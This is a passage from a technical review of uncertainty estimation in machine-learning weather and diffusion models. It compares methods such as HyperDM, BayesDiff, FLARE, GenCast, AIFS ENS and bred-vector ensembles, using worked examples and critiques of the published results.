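| 800 | 0.000002 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

HyperDM's error levels off near 0.01, the variance of the noise, which suggests that the assumed peak is right and that the errors include the noise. With 100 points the error is about 0.14, of which noise explains only 0.01. The epistemic estimate is hundreds of times too small to explain the rest, so all ten weight sets must have produced nearly the same error.

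The Bayesian network was less accurate than HyperDM on all but the smallest dataset, took more than twice as long to train, and was more than ten times slower at prediction. But its epistemic estimates were close to its actual errors for the three smaller datasets and too low only for the largest. HyperDM's estimate decreases with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should, but in this test it indicated almost nothing about the size of the forecast error.

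### A metal implant and a hot spot

Chan and colleagues also tested HyperDM on two image tasks. In the first, the model reconstructs a chest CT scan from only 45 noisy X-ray views, after training on 1,000 scans. In the second, it forecasts a map of surface air temperature six hours ahead. The 1,240 training and test maps come from Januaries between 2009 and 2018 in ERA5, an archive of past weather analyses from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

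They compared HyperDM with an ensemble of ten separately trained diffusion models and with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network as a low-compute substitute for sampling its weights. In their version of dropout, each random pattern switches off 30% of the values at every layer and stays fixed for 100 samples, so it acts like one set of weights. All three methods used ten weight sets or dropout patterns, with 100 samples from each.

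| Method | Training time, CT (minutes) | PSNR, CT | PSNR, temperature | CRPS, CT | CRPS, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 47 | 30.3 | 31.3 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Ten separate networks | 441 | 35.0 | 32.8 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| HyperDM | 49 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

HyperDM was as accurate as the ten networks and took about a ninth of the computation to train. Dropout took as little computation to train as HyperDM but was clearly less accurate, probably because the network makes every forecast with some of its parts missing. Prediction took three to four minutes per input for all three methods.

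To test the epistemic estimates, the experimenters added features absent from the training data. In a CT scan with metal implants added along the spine, HyperDM and the ten networks showed high epistemic uncertainty at the implants, but dropout did not. When the experimenters added a hot spot over northeastern Canada to a temperature map, HyperDM isolated it better than the ten networks did, while dropout missed it and marked parts of the central United States instead. With four or fewer sets of weights, HyperDM's map showed too little uncertainty around the hot spot and too much elsewhere.

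These results are encouraging, but each is a single picture judged by eye, with no count of how often the methods succeed. The inserted features are also much stranger than most unfamiliar weather. A method can show that an implant is more uncertain than the lung beside it and still badly misestimate both uncertainties, as the sine test suggests.

The hypernetwork is also difficult to scale up. Its output layer usually has to grow in proportion to the number of weights it generates, so a hypernetwork for a large weather model could be far bigger than the weather model itself. Chan and colleagues suggest more efficient ways of generating weights as future work.

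### Laplace approximations and BayesDiff

A Laplace approximation avoids both retraining and a second network. It takes a trained network and examines how the loss changes around the final weights. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves from its trained value, the fewer other values would fit the data about as well. The method therefore models the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained ones, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature. For example, if the loss is a negative log-probability that depends on one weight w as 50(w − 2)², its second derivative is 100, so the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.01.

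For a network with p weights the curvature is a p × p matrix. With 456 million weights, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ entries. Many researchers therefore apply the approximation only to the last layer and treat all earlier layers as certain. Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, use this shortcut to get a variance for each pixel of the predicted noise at each denoising step. They then carry the variance through the sampler. For DDPM the rule is

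Var(x_{t−1}) = a_t² Var(x_t) − 2a_t b_t Cov(x_t, ε̂_t) + b_t² Var(ε̂_t) + β_t

To estimate the covariance, BayesDiff passes about ten slightly different versions of x_t through the network. The last term in the rule is noise from the sampler, so the result mixes uncertainty about the weights with sampling noise. The rule for DDIM doesn't have this term.

Kou and colleagues tested whether the total could identify bad images. They generated 60,000 images and kept the 50,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and where lower is better. FID fell from 7.24 to 6.81 for one image model and from 8.68 to 8.48 for another.

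BayesDiff's gain was even smaller in a later comparison. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) kept 10,000 of 12,000 images. Random selection gave an FID of 11.31, BayesDiff 11.20 and their method 10.14. Their method uses the same last-layer approximation as BayesDiff but keeps the weights fixed while generating an image, whereas BayesDiff draws new weights at every step. It regenerates each image with five sets of weights, starting from the same noise, and measures how much the results differ.

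The choice of what to compare seems to matter most. Jazbec and colleagues compare images through CLIP, a pretrained network that summarises their content. When they compared pixels instead, their uncertainty estimate became as sensitive to cluttered backgrounds as BayesDiff's. They acknowledge that relying on CLIP limits the method to natural images, so a weather forecaster could not use it without changing it.

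### FLARE: carrying weight uncertainty through each step

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, try to measure only the uncertainty that comes from the weights. Their method, FLARE, fixes all the sampler's random draws, both the starting noise and the noise added at each step. It then calculates how much the final sample would change if the weights varied within their Laplace approximation.

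Let W be the covariance of the weights, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives that gives the response of each network output to each weight at step t. If a single output changes by 3 for each unit of a weight with variance 0.01, that weight adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the output. For all outputs and weights together, the covariance after one step from a known x_t is approximately

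Cov(x_{t−1} | x_t) ≈ β̃_t I + b_t² J_t W J_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Gupta and colleagues call the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. FLARE discards the first and accumulates the second along the denoising path. With C_t as the covariance of the partly denoised sample, the recursion is

C_{t−1} = a_t² C_t + b_t² J_t W J_tᵀ

and it starts from C_T = 0, because the starting noise does not depend on the weights. The sum of the diagonal of C₀ is the sample's uncertainty score.

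The recursion adds the contributions of different steps as if they were unrelated, although the same uncertain weights act at every step. The exact calculation would include a cross term between the steps. Gupta and colleagues argue that this term becomes negligible as the weights become more certain, but in their derivation it shrinks at the same rate as the term they keep. Their simulations are better evidence, because including the cross term changed the score by less than 0.03% in every run.

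The recursion also leaves out a second effect, which those simulations do not test. If different weights change x_t, the network receives a different input at the next step, and a good denoiser partly corrects the deviation. For example, when the data are standard Gaussian and the network is perfect, each DDPM step multiplies a deviation in x_t by √α_t, but FLARE's recursion multiplies it by 1/√α_t. Over steps whose α_t multiply to 0.01, the real deviation shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the recursion makes it ten times larger, so the variance is too large by a factor of 10,000.

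The covariance term in the BayesDiff rule captures part of this correction. FLARE's scores may still rank samples well, because the same factors apply to every sample, but the example is a good reason not to read the scores as variances in the units of the data.

### A random subset of the weights

The full matrix W is too large to compute for a big network. FLARE therefore picks m weights uniformly at random from all layers, calculates the curvature for those weights only, and uses the matching columns of J_t. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of this approximation falls in proportion to 1/√m. They argue that no comparable guarantee holds for the last-layer method, which leaves out the earlier layers however much computing power is available.

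However, the proof requires at least as many sampled weights as there are numbers in the training data. One training set has 8,000 series of 80 values, or 640,000 numbers, and the network trained on it has only 72,496 weights. The theorem therefore does not cover this experiment, and the case for using a random subset of weights rests on the experimental results.

### Filtering experiments

The first experiment uses points in a plane that form nine tight clusters on a square grid. A diffusion model trained on them sometimes produces points in the empty space between clusters. BayesDiff gave many of these points low uncertainty, and the last-layer method gave them even lower uncertainty. FLARE gave them high uncertainty, so a simple threshold removed them.

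The other three experiments use short artificial time series: sine waves of either sign, chirps (waves whose frequency rises) and damped waves (which die away). For each method, the experimenters kept the half of the generated series with the lowest uncertainty, or the lowest quarter for the chirps. They then trained a classifier to distinguish generated series from training series. "Gap closure" is the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that the filter removed. For example, if its accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, the gap closure is 75%. The area under the curve (AUC) also measures the classifier's success, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

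| Series | BayesDiff: gap closure | AUC | Last layer: gap closure | AUC | FLARE: gap closure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 13% | 0.62 | 47% | 0.58 | 93% | 0.50 |
| Chirps | 42% | 0.66 | 59% | 0.59 | 74% | 0.53 |
| Damped waves | 10% | 0.69 | −19% | 0.78 | 85% | 0.51 |

FLARE was best on all three. (For the damped waves, the paper's text gives FLARE's gap closure as 76%, not 85%.) The last-layer method uses the same recursion as FLARE, so the difference in their results comes from the choice of weights. For the chirps, FLARE sampled 4,412 weights from the whole network and did better than the last-layer method, which used all 10,320 weights of the final layer. This is good evidence that much of the relevant uncertainty lies in earlier layers, at least in these small networks.

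This test is weaker evidence that FLARE has isolated epistemic uncertainty, because any score that is high for samples unlike the training data would do well on it, whatever the score measures. In the image comparison by Jazbec and colleagues, a "realism" score based only on distance from real images, and not on the model's weights, reached an FID of 9.76, better than their uncertainty method's 10.14. The FLARE experiments also have no test like the sine-curve one, where the size of an estimate can be compared with an actual error.

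### Why per-step noise is not aleatoric uncertainty

Gupta and colleagues call the sampler's per-step noise aleatoric, and so do Wan, Qu and Liu (2026) in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*. Wan, Qu and Liu add that this uncertainty is "fully determined" once the noise schedule and sampling strategy are fixed. That is true of the noise, and it is a good reason not to call it aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the outcome given the input, so the designer of a sampler cannot set it.

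In the sine-curve test, for example, the true variance rises from 0.01 to 0.64 across the four noise levels, so the aleatoric uncertainty becomes 64 times larger. The per-step variance β̃_t depends only on the schedule, so it would be the same for all four networks if they shared one schedule. The networks differ in what they have learned from their datasets, which affects the samples through ε̂_t.

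The problem is clearer with DDIM, which adds no noise at each step. Gupta and colleagues accept that this makes their aleatoric term zero. But when they ran the grid experiment with DDIM, the samples still spread over all nine clusters because the starting noise differed. Changing the sampler cannot make an outcome predictable. The aleatoric uncertainty that one network represents is the variance of its finished samples over all sampling noise, which is what HyperDM's within-model term measures.

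The label doesn't harm FLARE's epistemic term, which holds the starting noise fixed along with the rest. But it weakens Gupta and colleagues' explanation that BayesDiff does poorly because it mixes in diffusion noise. For DDPM, the rule adds the same β_t to every sample at a given step, which can change their ranking only indirectly, through the covariance term. For DDIM, it adds nothing, yet BayesDiff still failed to flag the points between clusters. The last-layer version of FLARE, which excludes sampling noise by design, did even worse there. The restriction to the last layer is therefore a more likely cause of BayesDiff's poor results than sampling noise.

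Wan and colleagues instead use the distinction to correct sampling. They treat the denoiser's error as extra random noise at each step, which makes the effective noise larger than the schedule specifies. They estimate this error with dropout and compensate for it, which improved the quality of generated molecules. The correction treats the errors as independent from step to step, but a trained network uses the same weights at every step, so its errors may push in the same direction and accumulate faster than independent noise would.

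### The uncertainty of one sample and of a whole forecast

HyperDM and FLARE both report an epistemic variance, but they measure different things, and their results can disagree completely. HyperDM averages over the sampling noise for each set of weights, then measures how much those means vary between sets. FLARE holds the noise fixed and measures how much a single sample changes with the weights.

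Suppose two equally plausible networks forecast whether a storm will go north (+1) or south (−1). One forecasts north when the starting noise is positive and south when it is negative, and the other does the opposite. Both give each path a 50% chance, so their forecast distributions are identical. Both means are 0, so HyperDM's epistemic variance is 0. But for any fixed starting noise, one network forecasts north and the other south. The variance between them is then 1, which is the entire variance of the forecast, and all of it is epistemic under FLARE's definition.

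FLARE's definition suits someone who wants to discard unreliable images or molecules, because that task needs a score for each sample. A forecaster who issues a probability needs to know whether other plausible networks would give a different one, which requires averaging over each network's sampling noise before comparing the networks. Comparing only their means can still miss disagreement. If one network always puts the storm over the city and another puts it an equal distance to the north or south with equal probability, their means are the same, and only a comparison of their whole distributions would show the difference.

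## GenCast and AIFS ENS: sampling from one starting state or from many

HyperDM and FLARE vary a network's weights, but two prominent AI weather ensembles, GenCast and AIFS ENS, use the same weights for every member. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. AIFS ENS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs four times a day, adds random noise inside a network trained on CRPS. Neither ensemble has between-model variance, so its members can differ only in their sampling seeds or starting states. The two systems therefore offer a fairly clean test of how much starting-state uncertainty sampling alone can capture.

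### How GenCast builds a 15-day forecast

GenCast describes the weather with 84 global maps on a quarter-degree grid, about 87 million numbers in all. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on ERA5 analyses from 1979 to 2018. It learns the distribution of the state 12 hours ahead, given the current state and the one 12 hours earlier. If X⁰ is the current state and X⁻¹ the one before it, the probability of a whole 15-day trajectory is a product of 30 such steps:

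p(X¹, …, X³⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = ∏ p(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹), for t = 0 to 29

For each forecast step, GenCast's sampler draws random noise on the sphere and refines it in 20 denoising steps, which take 39 passes through the network. The result is a change in the weather, which GenCast adds to the current state. The new state becomes an input for the next forecast step, which begins with fresh noise. A 15-day forecast takes 1,170 passes, or about eight minutes on one chip.

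Twelve hours ahead, the members differ only a little, because large-scale weather is nearly deterministic over such a short time. But each member then continues from its own state, so the early differences grow as they would between perturbed starting states, and each step adds new noise. Seven days before Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in 2019, GenCast's members predicted a wide range of tracks, and one day before landfall they nearly agreed. A deterministic network returns the same output for the same input, so 50 members started from one analysis would be identical.

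### Four ways to start the ensemble

Starting every member from one analysis ignores the error in that analysis. ECMWF estimates this error with an ensemble of data assimilations (EDA), which computes the analysis several times with perturbed observations and a perturbed model. ERA5's EDA has nine perturbed members and a control, at half the resolution of the main analysis.

In an appendix to the preprint, Price and colleagues describe four ways to start GenCast. The simplest gives every member the same two consecutive analyses. Another gives each member its own pair of analyses from the EDA, which better reflects the uncertainty that remains after the observations are used, but these analyses are coarser and their spread tends to be too small. A third adds the difference between one EDA member and the EDA mean to the main analysis. This keeps the quality of the main analysis and uses the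 EDA only for the size and shape of the uncertainty. It gave the best results beyond the shortest lead times, and the preprint's main results use it.

The last method adds a further perturbation drawn from a Gaussian process, which produces random fields that vary smoothly over the globe. The fields had a correlation length of 1,200 km and a standard deviation 8.5% as large as that of six-hour weather changes. They improved forecasts from GraphCast, a deterministic network, at longer lead times, but reduced GenCast's skill at all but the smallest amplitudes.

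The preprint compares the first and third methods. The differences in CRPS were so small that the chart's colour scale covers only ±2%. With or without EDA perturbations, GenCast had a better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on about 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The perturbations mainly affected the spread. Without them, the spread–skill ratio was closer to 1 for the first step or two but somewhat too low overall. From two or three days onward, the perturbed ensemble was generally better calibrated.

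Price and colleagues consider the early advantage of starting every member from the same state an artefact of scoring against a single analysis. As the lead time approaches zero, an ensemble scores best when every member matches the analysis exactly, even if the analysis is wrong. A weaker version of this problem probably persists at longer lead times. Each ERA5 analysis combines new observations with an earlier forecast, so some errors can carry over from the starting analysis to the one used for scoring, and ignoring them does not hurt an ensemble's score. The comparison therefore shows that EDA perturbations add little to a forecast of future analyses, though they may add more to a forecast of the real atmosphere.

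In the version published in *Nature*, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) dropped the perturbations and started every member from the same two analyses, so all of the ensemble's spread comes from sampling seeds. GenCast beat ENS on 97.2% of the combinations, compared with 97.4% in the preprint, and its spread–skill ratios were typically just below 1. Price and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring "does not reward representing initial condition uncertainty".

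### Perturbing a deterministic network

Price and colleagues also built GenCast-Perturbed, a deterministic network with GenCast's architecture, and started it from analyses with added Gaussian-process noise. Its CRPS matched or beat that of ENS on 82% of the combinations, but GenCast outperformed GenCast-Perturbed on 99%, and GenCast-Perturbed's spread was much too small. In the preprint, GraphCast's spread was also too small, even with both EDA and Gaussian-process perturbations. ECMWF tried starting its own deterministic network, AIFS, from the perturbed states of its physics-based ensemble. A chart by Clare in *AIFS a data driven probabilistic weather forecasting system* shows a considerable gap between spread and error, labelled "Overconfident!".

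A network trained on squared error predicts only the mean outcome, so perturbing its input captures the variance due to the starting state but leaves out the noise in the outcome. Its forecasts also look blurred.

The other reason is that a perturbation may not grow. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) describes growth with a matrix A, which turns a small change δ in the starting state into a change of about Aδ some time later. The growth factor is |Aδ| / |δ|. If A triples changes in one direction and halves them in another, the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction. Random noise is spread across all directions, and it may take days to organise into patterns that affect large-scale weather.

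Forecasting centres therefore also use singular vectors, the perturbations with the largest growth factors. Winkler and Denhard looked for similar perturbations for Pangu-Weather, a deterministic network, by running it repeatedly on perturbed states, and found some that grew from the start of the forecast.

### Can a sampler absorb errors in the analysis?

*ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for its own generative weather model that may also explain GenCast's good results from identical starts. A physics-based model computes what follows from the state it receives, without accounting for the slight errors in that state. A generative model learns from pairs of analyses, each with its own errors, so the distribution it learns should already include the effect of those errors.

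A toy calculation supports this. Suppose that the atmosphere is deterministic, that a small error doubles with each forecast step, and that each analysis has an independent random error with variance 1. After one step, the error from the starting analysis has doubled, so its variance is 4. The next analysis adds its own error, with variance 1, so it scatters around the best forecast with variance 5 even though the atmosphere is deterministic. A sampler trained on pairs of consecutive analyses learns this variance, so it needs no perturbed starts, and adding them would count the starting error twice.

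ERA5, which combines observations in 12-hour windows, shows a trace of the effect. Price and colleagues note that steps within one window are less spread out than steps from one window to the next. The atmosphere does not behave differently when a window ends, so the extra spread presumably comes from new observations correcting the analysis. GenCast's 12-hour steps always cross into a new window, so the network learns this extra spread as if it were part of the weather.

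The explanation gets weaker over several steps. In the toy example, the sampler's second step doubles the deviations from the first, which raises their variance from 5 to 20, and then adds another 5, for a total of 25. The correct variance is 16 + 1 = 17, because the starting error occurred only once and has doubled twice.

A network that receives two consecutive analyses can partly avoid this double counting. It can infer some of the error in the second analysis from how that analysis differs from what the first one implied. For an ideal sampler with both analyses, the two-step variance in the example is about 15, close to the 13.8 that is correct given the extra information. GenCast uses two states, and Price and colleagues found that this worked better than one, though they attribute the improvement to the variables missing from the grid. GenCast's spread–skill ratios show no sign of serious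 double counting.

A sampler can learn only about errors that later analyses correct. Suppose the dynamics double an error between one analysis and the next. If the first analysis has error e and the second has error 2e, both are wrong, but the pair fits the deterministic dynamics perfectly, so the sampler learns no spread from it. This is most likely where observations are sparse, because the analysis there relies heavily on the previous forecast. A sampler may therefore learn too little uncertainty where the analysis is least certain.

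The sampler also could not detect a day with unusually poor observations, for example after a satellite failure, because GenCast's input contains the analysis but not the number or quality of the observations behind it. Suppose the error variance is 1 on nine days out of ten and 11 on the tenth. The average is 2, and if the input does not distinguish the days, the sampler learns a variance of 2 for every day. This is right on average, but underconfident on ordinary days and badly overconfident on the tenth. The sampler can still learn that errors are larger over a certain ocean or in a certain kind of storm, because the input shows both.

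An EDA can respond to a day with poor observations because ECMWF reruns it for each date with the observations then available. ECMWF also uses it to estimate how forecast errors depend on the situation. The GenCast comparison averages over a year, so a benefit confined to a few dates would barely change the result. A better test would score forecasts from dates with poor observations against measurements that the analysis had not used.

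ArchesWeatherGen gives the explanation little further support. Couairon and colleagues do not perturb the starting state, and the spread–skill ratio of their first diffusion version was only 0.7 after one day and 0.88 after ten. They attribute this to overfitting in the deterministic network that supplies the average forecast. Switching to a newer variant of diffusion, scaling up the sampling noise and fine-tuning on a year that the deterministic network had not seen brought the ratio close to that of ENS. They suggest that a diffusion model may not need perturbed starts to have the correct spread, and they consider GenCast's gain of less than 1% from EDA perturbations too small to justify the added complexity. However, scaling up the noise can correct the total spread whether or not the noise resembles the error in the analysis.

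### How noise enters AIFS ENS

AIFS ENS began as a research model called AIFS-CRPS. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) give each member fresh Gaussian noise at every six-hour step, with separate values for each point of the network's internal grid. A small network processes the noise and feeds it into the main network's layer normalisations. Layer normalisation standardises its inputs, then multiplies them by a scale and adds an offset. The scale and offset are normally fixed after training, but in AIFS-CRPS they depend on the noise, so the noise can alter the calculation in each of the 16 layers of the network's central part. Each step needs one pass through the network, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes, compared with GenCast's 1,170.

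During training, two or four members start from the same unperturbed analysis, and the loss compares them with a later analysis. With two members, the fair CRPS is 0 whenever one equals the observation, however far away the other is. Lang and colleagues address this flaw with an "almost fair" score, which is 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. In that case, it adds a penalty of 1.25% of the other member's distance from the observation, enough to discourage large errors.

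The later stages of AIFS ENS training run the network for up to 12 steps, or 72 forecast hours, before adjusting the weights. The loss can then penalise spread that grows too quickly over several steps, as in the toy example. GenCast trains only on single steps, so its loss cannot do this.

Lang and colleagues say the noise represents "model uncertainty". In physics-based forecasting, that term refers to random changes to a model's equations that account for its known simplifications. But the noise in AIFS-CRPS produces within-model variance, because the weights stay the same. ECMWF's guide for forecasters, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, lists only two sources of spread, the injected noise and the perturbed starting states.

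### Starting perturbations in the operational system

ECMWF made AIFS ENS operational in 2025, with 50 perturbed members and one control. The control starts from the unperturbed analysis but still receives noise inside the network (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The other members start from states perturbed with the EDA and singular vectors, as in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

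This differs from training, where every forecast started from an unperturbed state. If the network has learned to use its noise to cover the average error of an analysis, the operational system adds much of that error a second time by perturbing the starting state. Lang and colleagues recognise the risk that the network will "alias initial condition uncertainty into model uncertainty". They say that training from perturbed states should in principle help, but warn that EDA perturbations are imperfect and that perturbed states may have different properties from ordinary analyses.

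AIFS ENS has too much spread for a range of variables. In AIFS-CRPS, the excess was clearest outside the tropics in 500 hPa geopotential, a measure of the height of the pressure surface that has about half the atmosphere's mass below it. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* also lists too much spread in temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, from day 2 to day 8.

Lang and Magnusson think the singular vectors are the likely cause. ECMWF adds them to make its physics-based ensemble more reliable, but AIFS ENS has smaller errors and may need a different amplitude. Double counting is another possible cause, and the two could act together. Smaller perturbations should help in either case, so an improvement would not by itself show which cause is responsible.

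The published tests do not settle the matter. Lang and colleagues report that first runs with a revised perturbation amplitude were more reliable, but they show no scores. Their 46-day forecasts used EDA perturbations without singular vectors, and their spread closely matched the error at all lead times for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large pattern of wind and rain that moves east through the tropics. That fits the suspicion about singular vectors, but the forecasts came from a coarser version of the network and concern a different quantity. A more decisive test would run AIFS ENS with no starting perturbations. If its spread–skill ratio stayed near 1, as GenCast's does, the noise would already represent most of the starting error that this score can detect.

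The control member partly shows how perturbed and unperturbed starts compare. According to ECMWF, it verifies better than the other members, possibly by the equivalent of 6 to 12 hours of lead time, because it starts from the unperturbed analysis. This is expected, since a perturbed start contains the analysis error plus an added perturbation. If the two are independent and equally large, the perturbed start has twice the error variance of the control. The control's advantage is weak evidence about whether the ensemble as a whole would be better without perturbations, because even useful perturbations make single members less accurate.

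ECMWF introduced version 2 of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026, with a new loss that covers several spatial scales. The documentation gives the starting state as the "operational IFS control initial condition" (the IFS is ECMWF's physics-based forecasting system). It still lists 50 perturbed members but does not specify how their starting states differ from the control's.

On the same day, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, including the method that produces the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF started version 1 of AIFS from the new analyses, errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on both the old and the new analyses removed the problem, apart from a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. The 20% measures forecast error, not spread, but it shows how closely these networks fit the analyses they train on. If a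 sampler has learned to allow for analysis error, that allowance may also become outdated when the analysis system changes.

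## Huge ensembles: perturbed inputs and retrained copies of a deterministic network

A deterministic network has no sampling seed, so its forecasts for one date can differ only if they start from different states or use different weights. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) varies both. Its network is a spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO), which does part of its calculation on wave patterns that cover the globe. It has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on ERA5 to predict 74 weather variables six hours ahead by minimising the squared error.

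The huge ensembles use 29 of 34 copies of the network, each trained from scratch with different random initial weights. Training each copy took 16 hours on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 119,000 GPU-hours for the 29 copies. A trained copy produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one GPU.

They settled on 29 because the spread of five-day forecasts levelled off at about that many networks. That is a sensible reason not to train more, but the spread does not reflect errors that all the networks share, however many there are. With 29 networks, the estimate of between-model variance is much more precise than it would be with a handful. Its standard error is about a quarter of the true value if the network means are normally distributed.

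### Breeding a perturbation

For the starting states, Mahesh and colleagues use bred vectors, a method that the US global ensemble once relied on. The aim is to find disturbances that grow quickly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take an analysis from shortly before the forecast starts and add random noise to one variable, the 500 hPa geopotential. The noise varies smoothly over distances of about 500 km.
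2. Run the network for one six-hour step from the perturbed analysis and from the original one.
3. Subtract one result from the other. The difference now covers all 74 variables.
4. Rescale the difference to a fixed size, separately in each hemisphere.
5. Add it to the next analysis and repeat steps 2 to 4, for three rounds in all.

One ensemble member starts from the analysis plus the final difference, and another from the analysis minus it. The fixed size is 0.35 times the network's typical error two days ahead, which is 0.37 °C for air temperature near the ground and about 0.5 metres per second for each wind component. The factor of 0.35 was tuned using forecasts for 2018.

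A toy calculation shows why random noise grows less than a bred vector of the same size. Suppose the state can change in 1,000 independent directions, and each forecast step triples a disturbance in one of them and halves it in the other 999. Random noise has the same variance in every direction, so one step multiplies its total variance by (9 + 999 × 0.25)/1,000, or about 0.26, which shrinks the noise to about half its size. But the growing direction now has a larger share of the variance, and rescaling does not change the shares. After three rounds of forecasting and rescaling, that direction has 98% of the variance, and the next step almost triples the disturbance. A bred vector that starts at the same size as random noise is therefore nearly six times as large one step later.

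In the real atmosphere, the directions in which perturbations grow depend on the weather, so Mahesh and colleagues breed new vectors for every start date, separately for each copy of the network.

Winkler and Denhard measured how the size of random noise changes in Pangu-Weather, using daily forecasts over three winter months. The noise shrank substantially in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to return to its original size. They attribute the shrinkage to the network's internal representation, which is much smaller than the weather map and so filters out fine detail.

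Singular vectors do grow from the first step. Winkler and Denhard's method of finding them also starts from noise, but it keeps earlier differences as well as the latest one. It removes from each new difference whatever the earlier ones already contain, until it has 96 independent directions. A 96 × 96 matrix then describes how the network transforms these directions, and its leading singular vectors are the combinations that grow most over the next 24 hours. Slightly less than a third of the 96 singular values indicated growth. They left building an ensemble from the vectors to later work, so their results cover growth but not forecast skill.

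### What the copies and the bred vectors each contribute

Mahesh and colleagues compared three ensembles on 52 start dates in 2018. The first ran all 29 copies from the same unperturbed analysis. The second ran a single copy with 29 bred vectors, each added and subtracted, for 58 members. The third combined the two sources by adding and subtracting one bred vector for each of the 29 copies, which also gave 58 members.

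The retrained copies alone had too little spread at first because they all start from the same state. At longer lead times, the forecast depends less on its starting state, and differences between the copies brought the spread–skill ratio towards 1. Bred vectors alone gave too little spread at three to five days because a single network cannot represent uncertainty about its own weights. The two sources therefore complement each other, with bred vectors mattering most early on and the copies later.

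On 732 forecasts from 2020, the combined ensemble still had too little spread at early lead times for every variable shown except 500 hPa geopotential. At longer lead times, its spread–skill ratio approached 1 and was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On four of five variables, its CRPS was worse, about equal to that of ECMWF forecasts made 12 to 18 hours further ahead. The two ensembles scored about the same for wind near the ground. Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge that GenCast has a better CRPS and spread–skill ratio.

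At about the same time, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards calibrated ensembles of neural weather model forecasts*, also combined bred vectors with several versions of a network, and found the resulting ensemble competitive with ECMWF's. They call starting-state uncertainty aleatoric and model uncertainty epistemic. Bred vectors mix the two, because the network produces them. Two copies with different weights produce different perturbations from the same analysis, so the spread that looks like starting-state uncertainty also depends on the weights.

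### An earlier ensemble whose spread shrank

Weyn, Durran and colleagues (2021) balanced perturbed inputs and retrained networks very differently in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models*, which aimed at forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Their network was far smaller, with 2.7 million weights and a grid spacing of about 150 km. They trained it eight times and saved four versions from each run, since versions from one run differed almost as much as versions from separate runs. They then ran these 32 versions from ten perturbed ERA5 analyses, giving 320 members.

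With one network and the ten analyses, the spread in temperature at 850 hPa fell for the first 36 hours and stayed far below the error. When Weyn and colleagues doubled the perturbations, the spread fell faster at first and was only modestly larger later. They conclude that the ERA5 perturbations contain little of the fastest-growing patterns.

The 32 versions, without any starting perturbations, did much better. Their spread was about 80% of the error at day 8 and nearly 95% at day 14. Adding the ten analyses changed almost nothing over those two weeks, but it helped at longer lead times once the team corrected the forecasts for bias.

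This effect is small partly because the spreads combine by adding their variances. If the starting perturbations alone gave a third of the spread that the networks gave, including them would raise the total by only 5%, since √(1 + 1/9) is about 1.05. Errors in the real starting state may matter more, because ERA5's perturbations are somewhat too small and this network damped them further. Weyn and colleagues note that Scher and Messori (2020) perturbed a similar network with singular vectors and got only slightly less spread than from retraining.

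### From 58 members to 7,424

In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) kept the same 29 copies but bred 128 vectors for each. Adding and subtracting each vector gives 256 members per copy and 7,424 in total. They ran this ensemble from each of the 92 days of June, July and August 2023. The forecasts took about 18,400 GPU-hours in total, less than a sixth of the GPU time used to train the copies.

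The overall CRPS at four, seven and ten days improved by less than about 5% compared with 58 members. A large gain was unlikely because the ordinary CRPS of a calibrated ensemble of m independent members is on average 1 + 1/m times its value for an unlimited ensemble, which puts 58 members within 2% of the limit.

Extra members help more with rare events. In one forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the 58 members in the smaller ensemble exceeded a threshold for extreme conditions, as did 1,340 of the 7,424 in the huge one. The estimated probability rose only from 17% to 18%, but 1,340 members describe the range of possible extremes far better than 10 do. In forecasts made ten days before a humid heatwave in Kansas City, some members of the huge ensemble matched both the temperature and the humidity that followed, while no member of ECMWF's ensemble did. The best member's error also fell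 by up to half as the ensemble grew, though Mahesh and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance which member will be best.

However, the 7,424 members come from only 29 networks. The larger ensemble samples the starting perturbations 128 times as densely, but it estimates the variance between networks hardly any better. Its rarest forecasts also depend on how the networks amplify a disturbance. If they do this wrongly, adding members will make the estimate of the tail more precise without correcting it.

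### Tiny errors that do not grow

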